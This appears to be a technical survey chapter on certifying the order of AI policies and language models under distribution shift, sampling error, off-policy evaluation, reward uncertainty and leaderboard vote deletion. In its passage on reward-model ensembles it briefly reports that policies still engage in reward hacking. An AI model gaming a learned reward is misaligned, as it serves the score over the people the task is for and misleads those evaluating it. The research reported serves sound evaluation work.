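Calibration on one policy is not enough to rank policies correctly. A judge that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated for a policy that is right 70% of the time, but it would give every other policy 0.7 as well.

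In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked calibration while a policy was changing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 100 steps, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, but Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated it beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models. They also checked whether each of the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training was correct, but didn't use the results for training.

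The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the next predicted word, scored 0.09 to 0.13 too low. Only variation in the error affects how a judge ranks versions of the policy from different stages of training, because a constant error lowers every score equally. The first judge would correctly order any two versions whose accuracy differed by more than 0.02, and the second any two that differed by more than 0.04.

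Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. On a standard maths test, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the first judge and to 75.5% with the second, but the difference between the judges could be due to chance. Training with the correct answers gave 76.9%. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version only once, and their company built the first judge, so the results need independent confirmation.

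The calibration did not carry over to harder problems. In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its scores were therefore 0.11 too high on average, whereas in the first run they were about 0.05 too low. Two policies scored on the same hard problems would share much of this error. But if one policy were scored on the usual problems and the other on the hard ones, the comparison could be wrong by about 0.16, eight times the variation during the first run.

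## How is an order certified against every shift of a given size?

To certify that policy A stays ahead of policy B, we specify the set of possible shifts and find the one that makes A's margin over B smallest. If that margin is positive, A stays ahead under every shift in the set. If it is negative, B overtakes A under that shift, and a team can judge whether the shift is plausible.

When only the mix of contexts changes, A's smallest margin is easy to compute for the usual sets of shifts. We treat the gaps as known here, though in practice they are estimated from a finite sample.

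### Moving probability from the largest gaps to the smallest

As we saw, a shift does the most damage when it moves probability from the contexts with the largest gaps to those with the smallest. To find the worst mix at a total variation distance of e, we sort the contexts by gap and remove probability from the one with the largest gap, moving to the next whenever one runs out, until we have removed e in total. Then we add e to the context with the smallest gap.

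In the running example, this gives the same flip radius as the span inequality, 0.35. The algorithm certifies more than the inequality when the largest gaps are rare. In the earlier variant where A leads by 0.90 on 1% of prompts, the inequality certifies only shifts below 0.078, which is also the margin. But the adversary can remove those prompts only once, which uses 0.01 of shift and lowers the margin by 0.010. The remaining 0.068 shrinks by 0.20 per unit of shift, so eliminating it takes another 0.34, and the flip radius is again 0.35.

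Another kind of set limits the density ratio, so that no kind of prompt can become more than W times as common. Mandal calls this a CVaR set, after conditional value at risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases. The worst mix gives the kind of prompt with the smallest gap as much probability as the limit allows, then the next smallest, until the probabilities sum to 1. For W = 2, the worst mix is 0.4 easy, 0.4 hard and 0.2 rare, with a margin of 0.04. The two policies tie at W = 3.33, when the worst mix has no easy prompts left. A team may find it easier to judge whether any kind of prompt could become three times as common than to judge a total variation distance.

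### The smallest KL shift that flips the order

We can also look for the smallest shift that overturns a claim, instead of fixing the size of the set. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) does this for claims about the effect of a public policy, such as "the average benefit exceeds the cost". For a policy ranking, the claim is that A's margin is positive, and the size of the smallest shift that makes it false is the flip radius in KL divergence.

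Spini proves that the smallest such shift reweights the contexts exponentially:

Q(x) = P(x) × exp(−λ × gap(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We raise λ from zero until the margin disappears.

| λ | Easy | Hard | Rare | Margin | KL from the old mix | −log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.221 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.294 |
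| 10.83 | 0.365 | 0.179 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The flip radius is 0.433 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Pinsker's inequality certified only 0.245.

The last column leads to a simple proof. A classical result, which Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, credit to Donsker and Varadhan, implies that for any new mix Q and any λ,

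average of (−λ × gap) under Q ≤ KL divergence + log Z.

If B ties with A or leads under Q, the left side is at least zero for every λ ≥ 0, so the divergence is at least −log Z. Hence

KL flip radius = maximum over λ ≥ 0 of −log [average under P of exp(−λ × gap)].

This dual form of the problem replaces a search over all possible mixes with a search over one number, λ, even if there are millions of contexts. Every λ gives a valid certificate, so a rough guess is safe. The guess λ = 5 already certifies 0.294.

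For a set with a fixed KL radius ρ, a similar formula gives the smallest margin:

maximum over α > 0 of {−α × log [average under P of exp(−gap/α)] − αρ}.

At ρ = 0.1 the result is 0.039, so A still leads by at least that much. Pinsker's inequality guarantees only 0.025.

*The s-value* expresses the same stability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the exponential of minus the flip radius. The closer the value is to 1, the more fragile the sign. Here the value is 0.65.

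Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say how much performance loss they would tolerate than how large a shift to expect. When comparing two policies, the natural threshold is a margin of zero. A team that would accept a deficit of up to 0.02 can set the threshold at −0.02 instead, which raises the radius from 0.433 to 0.67 in KL divergence and from 0.35 to 0.45 in total variation.

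None of these radii covers kinds of prompt that were absent from the old mix. Spini considers this restriction natural because an experiment provides no evidence about groups it didn't include.

### Why separate worst cases reject good comparisons

One policy can outperform another under every shift of a given size even if their ranges of returns overlap. Comparing these ranges is common under uncertainty, but it ignores the fact that both policies face the same shift. For shifts of up to 0.1 in total variation, A's return lies between 0.68 and 0.82, and B's between 0.63 and 0.73. The ranges overlap, yet A leads by at least 0.05 under every mix of prompts in the set. A's return is lowest when rare prompts double and B's is highest when they disappear, which can't both happen in the same mix.

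In the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley did much to develop, the comparison of ranges is called interval dominance. Minimising the margin belongs to another rule, maximality, which keeps every option that no other option beats under all the distributions considered. Interval dominance implies a positive minimum margin, but the converse can fail. In the running example, interval dominance gave the earlier radius of 0.058 and maximality gave 0.35. Matthias Troffaes has compared these and other rules for the same setting.

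*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) makes the same point about replacing a policy already in use. The standard test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old one. If the uncertainty is large, even the old policy fails this test against itself. In our example, a copy of A would fail because its worst return, 0.68, is below A's best, 0.82, even though the two always have the same return.

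Many robust methods instead rank policies by their worst-case returns. This ranking never contradicts a certificate. If A beats B under every shift, it does so under the shift that is worst for A, and B's worst-case return is no higher than its return under that shift. But a higher worst-case return doesn't prove that a policy leads under every shift.

Ranking policies by worst-case return can reveal little when every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose the rewards in the running example are success rates, so A succeeds on 75% of prompts and B on 68%, and the shifts considered are all joint shifts in prompts and outcomes within some KL radius. The worst case then makes failures more common, so each policy's worst-case return depends only on its current success rate. A does not rank below B at any radius, even though B leads under some of the shifts once the radius exceeds 0.433. In *Factored DRO*,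 Mu, Chandak and colleagues observed a related failure in experiments with 0-or-1 rewards, where robust training led to the same policy as ordinary training.

### Certifying more than two policies

Add a cautious policy D with a reward of 0.67 on every prompt. The order is now A (0.75), B (0.68) and D (0.67).

| Pair | Margin | Span of the gap | Flip radius (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
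| B over D | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| A over D | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.114 |

Certifying each policy against the next one down certifies the whole order. If A beats B and B beats D under every shift in the set, then A also beats D under all of them. Twelve policies therefore require 11 comparisons instead of 66. The flip radius of the whole order is the smallest flip radius among neighbouring pairs, here 0.02.

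If only the top place matters, the leader has to be certified against every rival, because a lower-ranked policy may overtake it under a smaller shift than the runner-up needs. A leads D by more than it leads B, but D needs a smaller shift to overtake A. This is because D does relatively well on rare prompts, where A is weak, while B shares most of A's weaknesses. A stays on top for all shifts below 0.114, almost six times the radius of the full order.

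### Shifts in prompts and rewards together

The rewards may also change or be wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) object to putting all these changes into a single set of joint distributions, because this wastes part of the budget on shifts that cannot happen. If the mix of contexts stays the same, for example, the worst case should not change it. If the mix changes, a team can often observe the new contexts and reweight the old data to match. They therefore keep the mix fixed and take the worst case only over the rewards in each context.

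Mu and colleagues let both the reward distribution and the mix of contexts shift, each within its own KL radius. They first find the worst average reward for each action in each context, then the worst mix of contexts given those rewards. Both steps use the dual formula.

The same two steps work for a margin. Suppose further labelling shows that the learned reward could overstate A's gap by at most 0.01 on easy and hard prompts, but by as much as 0.10 on rare ones. Subtracting these amounts leaves gaps of 0.09, 0.04 and −0.20, with an average of 0.051 and a span of 0.29. The order then holds for any shift in the mix below 0.176. With a limit of 0.10 for every prompt, the margin would have been −0.03 before any shift, and we could not have certified the order. It is therefore worth bounding the reward error separately for each kind of prompt.

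*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where the new policy and the new mix of contexts are known but the old data cover them poorly. Its reward model combines a fit to the data with a default guess, and gives the data less weight for context-action pairs that are much more common under the new policy and mix than under the old ones. The method estimated policy values more accurately than the methods it was compared with in over 90% of tests where only the policy changed, and in 72% of tests where the contexts changed too. But two policies that both move far from the data receive nearly the same default score, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

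### Sets of possible dynamics

In tasks with many steps, the usual set contains every environment whose transition probabilities for each state and action stay within a given distance of the estimated ones. A single policy's worst return over such a set is easy to compute, because the worst transition in each state can be found separately. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the minimum margin is NP-hard even for two fixed policies, so no known method is fast on all large problems. It is harder because both policies must be compared in the same environment, and a transition that hurts one may also hurt the other.

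Certifying the order is easy when the dynamics under the old policy are known exactly, because its return is then fixed and only the new policy's worst return has to be computed. Petrik and colleagues assume this as an approximation, since the data usually come from the old policy and describe its transitions best.

Whether subtracting first helps depends on which changes the set allows together. In the two-path example, suppose the chance of permanent failure can rise to 0.001 per step, independently on each path. In the worst case for A, the whole risk falls on A's path and B leads by 0.031. The two policies share no states after the first step, so no changes cancel in the subtraction, and comparing ranges would give the same answer. If both paths must carry the same risk, because one component causes the failures on both, A leads by at least 0.045. The standard state-by-state set cannot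 represent that link, so an engineer who knows about the shared component can certify an order that could not be certified with the standard set.

### When no order can be certified

For shifts of up to 0.15, A is certified above B but not above D, because D could lead A by 0.025 and A could lead D by 0.17. The result is a partial order, with A above B and D not ranked against either. If the team has to choose one policy, the choice depends on the decision rule it uses.

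| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A or D | Only B always loses to another policy |
| Highest worst-case return | D | 0.67, against 0.645 for A |
| Minimax regret | A | At most 0.025 lost, against 0.17 for D |
| Keep D unless a rival is certified | D | A might be worse |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. It seems the best of these rules when both policies are new and neither could do serious harm, because it compares the policies under the same shift. Choosing D for its worst-case return would protect 0.025 of return but risk losing 0.17. Keeping the base policy makes more sense if D is already in use and the learned reward might miss harm that a new policy would cause.

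A team that can recognise the kind of prompt can use A on easy prompts and D on all others, rather than accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole. The combined policy earns 0.83 and does no worse than D on any kind of prompt, so no change in the mix of prompts can put D ahead of it. For shifts of up to 0.15, it leads D by at least 0.127. Petrik and colleagues aim for this kind of improvement in tasks with many steps, using the new policy in states where the model of the dynamics is accurate and the old policy elsewhere.

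They also show that randomising can help. Suppose there are two possible environments, and the old policy earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One new action earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Neither guarantees a gain, because each improves on the old policy in only one environment. Choosing between them by a coin toss raises the average reward by 0.5 in both environments.

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let a policy abstain from choosing an action. Their method finds a set of policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one, and abstains in contexts where they disagree. During training, abstaining receives the average reward of the two available actions plus a small bonus. To get a usable policy, they use the base policy wherever the learned policy abstains, and adopt the result only if a test on separate data shows an improvement.

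In simulations with more than 2,000 runs, this procedure adopted a policy worse than the base policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more data points, it found improvements more often than the methods it was compared with. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the best estimated return worked better.

The bonus can also be interpreted as protection against reward shifts. If the rewards may shift by up to α in Wasserstein distance, a policy that always chooses the same action can lose up to α, but one that tosses a coin between the two actions can lose only up to α/2. Maximising the worst-case return is therefore the same as abstaining with a bonus of α/2, except that a coin toss replaces each abstention. In the running example with α = 0.08, this means using A's answers on easy prompts and B's on rare ones, where the gaps are 0.10 in size, and tossing a coin on hard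 prompts, where the gap is only 0.05.

### Training against the worst case

Developers can also use the same sets earlier, when they fit the reward and train the policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) does this with total variation. For each small batch of labelled comparisons, its algorithm starts from equal weights and finds the weights within the chosen distance that make the average loss largest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce that weighted loss. This is the same kind of reallocation as in the worst-case margin. With ten comparisons and a distance of 0.1, the best-fitted comparison loses all its weight and the worst-fitted one counts double.

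They then train the policy the same way, giving more weight to prompts where its learned reward, minus the usual KL penalty, is low. They also adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a base model with 2 billion parameters on about 400,000 comparisons and tested the resulting models on other data sets. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, most clearly on reasoning tasks, and the robust policies also did better.

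This is evidence that reweighting helps under the tested shifts, but it doesn't certify any ranking. The guarantees cover how close training comes to the best worst-case loss or return, not the margin between two finished policies. If a comparison fits badly because the labeller clicked the wrong button, the method also gives extra weight to that mistake.

To rank policies, a team can train them by any method and then find the smallest margin between them across all shifts of the given size. Mandal's method for choosing treatments comes closer to combining these two steps, but a policy's worst-case lead over the policy that does the opposite doesn't certify a lead over the other candidates.

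### Choosing the size of the set

A certificate is useful only if the real shift is likely to fall inside the set. Spini suggests comparing the flip radius, the smallest shift that would overturn a finding, with differences between real populations. His main application is an Oregon experiment that offered health insurance to low-income households by lottery. He uses KL divergence to measure how far other states differ from the Oregon participants in age, race, gender, education and urban residence, and compares the results with each finding's flip radius.

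The data for other states lack some relevant characteristics, such as health, so the divergence for the observed characteristics is only a lower bound on the total. Spini multiplies this bound by 1 + κ, with κ set to 0, 0.2 or 1. Setting κ to 1 assumes that the missing characteristics add as much divergence as all the observed ones together.

A developer could do the same with records of past prompts. If the largest change in any earlier month was a doubling of rare prompts, its KL divergence was 0.046. Doubling that to allow for unrecorded differences gives 0.092, well below the flip radius of 0.433. For B and D, the flip radius is only about 0.001, so a change much smaller than the largest recorded one could reverse their order.

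KL divergence also affects how quickly a team would notice a harmful shift. Each prompt from the new mix adds, on average, evidence against the old mix equal to the divergence in nats. At 0.433 nats per prompt, about 16 prompts would make the smallest harmful mix a thousand times as likely as the old one, if the team knows which mix to look for. At 0.001 nats, it would take about 7,000. Monitoring can therefore detect a shift that threatens A's lead over B in time, even if nobody can rule out a large shift in advance, but it would be too slow for B's tiny lead over D.

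### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) argue that sets defined only by a distance contain many implausible distributions. In a medical data set, for example, the worst case might pair patients' characteristics with outcomes in ways that no hospital would ever see. Policies chosen for such cases can be needlessly cautious.

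One approach replaces the distance with a causal model, in which an equation describes how each variable depends on its causes. The coefficients can vary within ranges found by fitting the equations to different parts of the data, such as different cities. The worst case must then be a shift that the equations can produce. This reportedly gives more accurate evaluations than the standard sets, especially when the range of possible mechanisms is wide. However, it requires someone to know the causes of each uncertain variable, which is more realistic for heart disease than for the wording of prompts.

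A simpler restriction is to let only some variables shift. *The s-value* includes a version that does this and keeps the distribution of everything else fixed given those variables. Suppose 80% of prompts are in English, where A leads by 0.08 on average, and 20% are in other languages, where it leads by 0.03. If only the mix of languages can change, A's average lead is always at least 0.03, so no shift puts B first. The negative gap on rare prompts no longer matters, because their share within each language stays the same. The certificate holds for an expansion into new countries only if people there ask for the same kinds of things as current users of the same language.

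A team that trains or selects a policy for the worst case may give up performance in ordinary conditions to guard against a shift that never comes. But when a team certifies an order, testing too large a set of shifts does no harm if the order holds, because it then also holds for every smaller set inside that one. If the order fails, the team can look at the prompt mix where it fails. For A and B, that mix has 45% rare prompts instead of 10%, and someone who knows the product can judge whether that could happen.

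## How much does an order depend on the data behind it?

The certificates in the previous section treat the gap between A and B in each context as known. In practice, a team estimates this gap from a finite set of test prompts, using a reward fitted to a limited number of human choices. Sometimes the team also has to use responses that came from neither policy. B could therefore have ranked first if the data had been different.

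### Testing both policies on the same prompts

Suppose a team draws prompts at random, scores each policy's answers with the learned reward and compares the averages. If A and B get separate sets of prompts, A may look worse only because it got more rare ones. Across contexts, A's expected reward has a variance of 0.0585 and B's has a variance of 0.0351, and with separate sets these add up to 0.0936. If both policies answer the same prompts, the team averages the gap function instead, and its variance is only 0.0036.

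Separate sets therefore need 26 times as many prompts per policy for the same precision. To estimate the margin to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, a team needs about 140 shared prompts, or about 3,600 for each policy if the sets are separate. The saving is large because A and B tend to earn low rewards on the same prompts (their rewards have a correlation of 0.99 across contexts). If one policy did well where the other did badly, sharing prompts would make the estimate less precise.

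These figures leave out the variation between a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the reward of a single response has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the policy's average for that prompt, both variances rise by 0.02 and the advantage of shared prompts falls from a factor of 26 to 4.8. Drawing ten responses per prompt raises it to 17.

The same principle holds in tasks with many steps. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Narang and co-workers as showing that directly estimating the difference between two policies can identify the best policy with much less data than estimating each return separately.

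### A confidence bound for the margin

For n independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit that exceeds the true margin with a probability of at most δ:

lower limit = measured margin − span of the gap × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With a measured margin of 0.07, a span of 0.20 and δ = 0.05, this limit is above zero with 13 or more prompts. But a sample of 13 prompts has a 25% chance of containing no rare prompts, so the guarantee comes largely from knowing the span in advance. A team that knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 has to allow for gaps from −1 to 1, so it needs 1,223 prompts. With the empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance, it needs about 290.

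The lower limit can replace the margin in a certificate. If the limit is 0.05, A stays ahead at that confidence level under any change in the mix smaller than 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 in total variation, again provided the span is right.

Twelve policies form 66 pairs, so at a 5% error rate for each pair, a few wrong rankings would not be surprising. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of pairs. This takes only 2.4 times as many prompts as a single comparison, because the limit depends on δ only through its logarithm. A team that only wants to name the best policy can divide by 11 instead, which takes 1.8 times as many. This works even if the team picks the leader after seeing the results, because a wrong leader must have beaten the truly best policy, and only 11 pairs include that policy.

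### Ranking from another policy's log

When live tests are too costly or dangerous, the team may have only a log of what the base policy did. Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new policy's density to the base policy's. The average of the weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, as long as the base policy has some chance of giving every response that the new one can give. To compare policies A and B, the team can weight each reward by A's ratio minus B's, which gives zero weight to responses that both policies give equally often.

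In a task with many steps, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the base policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the new policy picks the first one 60% of the time. The ratio at each step is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its square averages 1.04. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a whole run is 1.04 raised to the number of steps.

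| Steps | Average square of the weight | Direct trials that 10,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 500 | 330 million | Practically none |

The last column divides the number of runs by the average square, which is a common rule of thumb.

Other methods avoid the product. Yang and colleagues estimate the density ratio between occupancy measures, one number for each state-action pair. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a network to predict, for each logged state and action, the reward plus the discounted value of the new policy's next action.

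### Probabilities instead of single estimates

Yang and colleagues' method, BayesDICE, produces a range of plausible returns for each policy. It uses a conservation rule for occupancy measures: the share of time spent in a state-action pair equals 1 − γ times the chance of starting there, plus γ times the chance of arriving there from the previous step. BayesDICE starts with a prior distribution over density ratios and shifts it towards ratios that nearly satisfy this rule on the logged data. It then draws sets of ratios from the shifted distribution and calculates one possible return from each set by multiplying the ratios by the logged rewards and averaging.

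A second procedure draws a return for each policy and scores every possible order as if those returns were true. After many draws, it picks the order with the best average score.

The choice of score matters most when a team draws up a shortlist for live tests. Top-k regret is the return of the best policy overall minus that of the best policy on a shortlist of k. Suppose policy E is known to earn 0.70 and policy G 0.69, while policy F earns 0.72 with probability 0.6 and 0.50 otherwise. F has the lowest expected return, 0.632, and the lowest pessimistic estimate. But the live test will show whether E or F is better, so the team can expect 0.712 from a shortlist of E and F, against 0.70 from E and G. This may be why ranking by a lower bound did poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. For a shortlist of one, picking the policy with the highest mean return always gives the lowest expected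 regret.

In tests on four small tasks, BayesDICE's intervals were narrow and contained the true return about as often as they should. But the method treats the uncertainty about each policy as independent, which is a weakness for ranking because all candidates are evaluated on the same log and their errors tend to be similar. Suppose policy A's estimated return is 0.07 higher than policy B's, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The probability that A is better is 84% if the errors are independent and 99.9% if their correlation is 0.9.

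Da, Jenkins and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, rank policies by how closely their actions match an expert's in the same states, without estimating returns. They repeat the comparison on resampled expert data to build a distribution of each policy's agreement with the expert. The probability that one policy ranks above another is the share of draws in which it agrees more with the expert. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the true order in four simple control tasks.

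| Method | Toy task | MountainCar | Acrobot | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.82 | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| BayesDICE | −0.47 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Plain agreement with the expert | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Every method that estimated returns had a negative correlation on at least one task. Plain agreement did almost as well as the full method, so most of the advantage seems to come from the expert data and not from the probabilities. The test also favored the method, because the candidates were snapshots from different stages of training, and later ones probably act more like an expert. A policy that found a better solution than the expert's would rank too low. Still, this ranking doesn't use a reward, so errors in a learned reward can't affect it, which makes it a useful second check where expert data exist.

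### When choosing is as hard as estimating

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, determining which of two policies is better is no easier than determining how good each one is.

The proof turns a method for choosing policies into a method for estimating returns. To estimate a policy's return, which lies between 0 and 1, it adds a rival policy with a fixed return of 0.5. If the method chooses the original policy, the proof raises the rival's return to 0.75; if it chooses the rival, the proof lowers that return to 0.25. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices give the return to within 0.01. A method that could always choose well from little data could therefore also estimate well from little data, which earlier results show is impossible. With two actions and 20 steps, choosing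 a policy within 0.1 of the best can take on the order of 50 million logged runs, whichever base policy produced the log.

This applies to the hardest environments. If all candidates have the same return, any choice is fine, even if the return is hard to estimate. FQE also works with a reasonable amount of data if the log covers everything the candidates do and the network can represent their values.

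Choosing among policies can still be hard in practice. Liu and colleagues trained candidates on half of a log from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and used the other half to choose among them. No method, including their own, consistently did better than picking at random. Their method picks the candidate whose value estimates are most consistent with the logged rewards and next states. This check can mislead, because a value function that is exactly 100 times too large is badly inconsistent with the rewards but still gives an optimal policy. In two simpler control tasks, it worked well to pick ten candidates with FQE and then choose among them with the consistency check.

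### Adding a few live trials

A small number of live trials can resolve much of the uncertainty that remains after evaluating policies on logged data. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) first estimate each candidate policy's return from logged data, then decide which policy to run next. They model returns with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a trial of one policy also updates the estimates for similar ones. Two policies count as similar if they take similar actions in the same logged states. At each step, the method runs the policy whose estimated mean return plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest.

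Across 16 simulated tasks with 50 or 200 candidates each, this method gave lower regret than using the log alone or dividing the live trials equally. In the robot-arm simulations, its regret fell to less than half that of the log alone within 100 trials, fewer than one per candidate. Dividing the trials equally did worse than the log alone at these budgets. On a real robot that stacks objects, FQE already ranked the policies very well, but the method improved on it in fewer than 200 evaluations.

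A poor starting estimate does harm. Some of the logged-data methods, including importance weighting, gave estimates that correlated negatively with the true ranks, so ignoring them could have been better. The similarity assumption can also fail. Two policies that differ in one action in a thousand can have quite different returns if that action causes permanent failure, as the performance difference lemma shows.

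In these experiments, the live trials measured the reward the researchers cared about. If a team scores live trials of a chatbot with the learned reward, the trials reduce sampling error but don't correct any error in the reward itself. To detect that error, people would have to judge the responses.

Zhang and colleagues consider a learner that can't run trials but can query a simulator. The learner chooses the situation, and a fixed collaborator policy chooses the action. Their method uses queries to settle undecided comparisons between policies rather than to cover every poorly covered state. It needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than simpler ways of allocating them to certify a nearly optimal policy. But if the collaborator never takes some action in a given situation, the learner can't learn about that action there by making more queries. If the order of two policies depends on that action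 and the log rarely contains it, even unlimited queries may not be enough to determine the order.

### How likely is A to be better, given the human choices?

So far the learned reward has been fixed, but the comparisons used to train it are also a limited sample. Bayesian inference gives a posterior distribution over the rewards that could explain the recorded choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each reward gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to those choices.

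Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made this practical for Atari games. They trained a network to summarise game states as a short list of features, then kept the features fixed and treated the reward as a weighted sum of them. Only the weights were uncertain, so drawing many rewards from the posterior was cheap. With such a reward, the margin is

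w · (average features under A − average features under B),

where w is the list of weights. Each draw of w gives one margin, and the share of positive margins is the probability that A beats B. The same draw has to score both policies, for the same reason that both should answer the same prompts.

In the running example, 80% of A's answers are long, against 30% of B's. Suppose the only uncertain weight is the bonus for length, and the team estimates it from comparisons between a long answer and an equally good short one. With 400 comparisons, the bonus has a standard error of about 0.10, which gives A's lead over B a standard error of 0.05. The lead is 0.07, or 1.4 standard errors, so the probability that A is better is 92%. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the lead falls to 0.01 and the probability rises to practically 100%.

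The accuracy of that probability depends on the model of how people choose. A habit of choosing longer answers inflates their learned reward. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, A's measured lead is 0.10 too high, and B is in fact better by 0.03. The posterior can't represent this habit, so extra labels raise the probability it assigns to the wrong order. To detect the problem, the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the longer answers helped users more.

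For large language models, developers often replace the posterior with an ensemble of reward models that start from different random settings. If they all rank A first, the order doesn't depend on chance in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models can make the same errors. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about responses unlike those in the training data.

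### Deleting the votes that matter most

Another way to test an order is to ask how few comparisons someone would have to delete to reverse it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this for Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards, which turn votes into a Bradley–Terry score for each model. Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so the test uses an approximation to find a promising set and then checks it exactly:

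1. Fit a score for every model to all the votes.
2. Pair the top model with each rival, starting with the closest. (To test the top five, pair each model inside the group with each one outside.)
3. For every vote, including those between other models, estimate how much its removal would change the gap between the two scores.
4. Delete the votes whose removal would reduce the leader's advantage most, up to a chosen share of the data.
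5. Refit all the scores without those votes. If the order has reversed, stop; otherwise go on to the next pair.

The estimate in the third step comes from calculus. Give each vote a weight of 1 and ask how the fitted scores respond when that weight falls slightly. Keeping a vote in the data contributes approximately

H⁻¹ x (y − p)

to the scores. Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability of a win according to the fitted scores. The vector x is +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, and the matrix H measures how firmly all the votes together fix the scores. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which doesn't follow from the likelihood. Any reversal the test reports still holds, because the last step refits the scores.)

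Surprising votes therefore have the most influence. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, a loss counts for −0.9 and a win for +0.1, so one loss cancels nine wins.

The table shows how many votes or games Huang and colleagues had to delete to change first place. The Chatbot Arena data are from when GPT-4 models led the ranking.

| Data | Judge | Deleted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
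| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. It had taken part in more matches than any other model, so a lack of data doesn't explain the change.

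The MT-bench ranking was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may explain this. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, so larger gaps at the top could also explain the result. Rankings from human judges were not consistently more or less stable than those from machine judges.

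### What the deletion test reveals about shifts

Deleting a share α of the votes shifts the data by a total variation distance of exactly α. When the test finds a reversal, some shift of that size therefore flips the order. For Chatbot Arena that size is 0.000035, which seems to leave the ranking with no stability.

A change in what users ask would rarely remove votes this selectively, though. The test selects votes by outcome as well as prompt, so it can drop two unusual losses and keep thousands of similar matches. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, the top model stayed first in all trials. The tiny share of votes needed to change the leader mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied.

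A lead can be statistically significant even if deleting a small share of the votes would erase it. In a vote between just two models, deleting about 1.96/√N of the N votes erases a lead that is barely significant at the 95% level. That share is 0.8% for 57,477 votes and 0.2% for a million. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which one model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Even in that ranking, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

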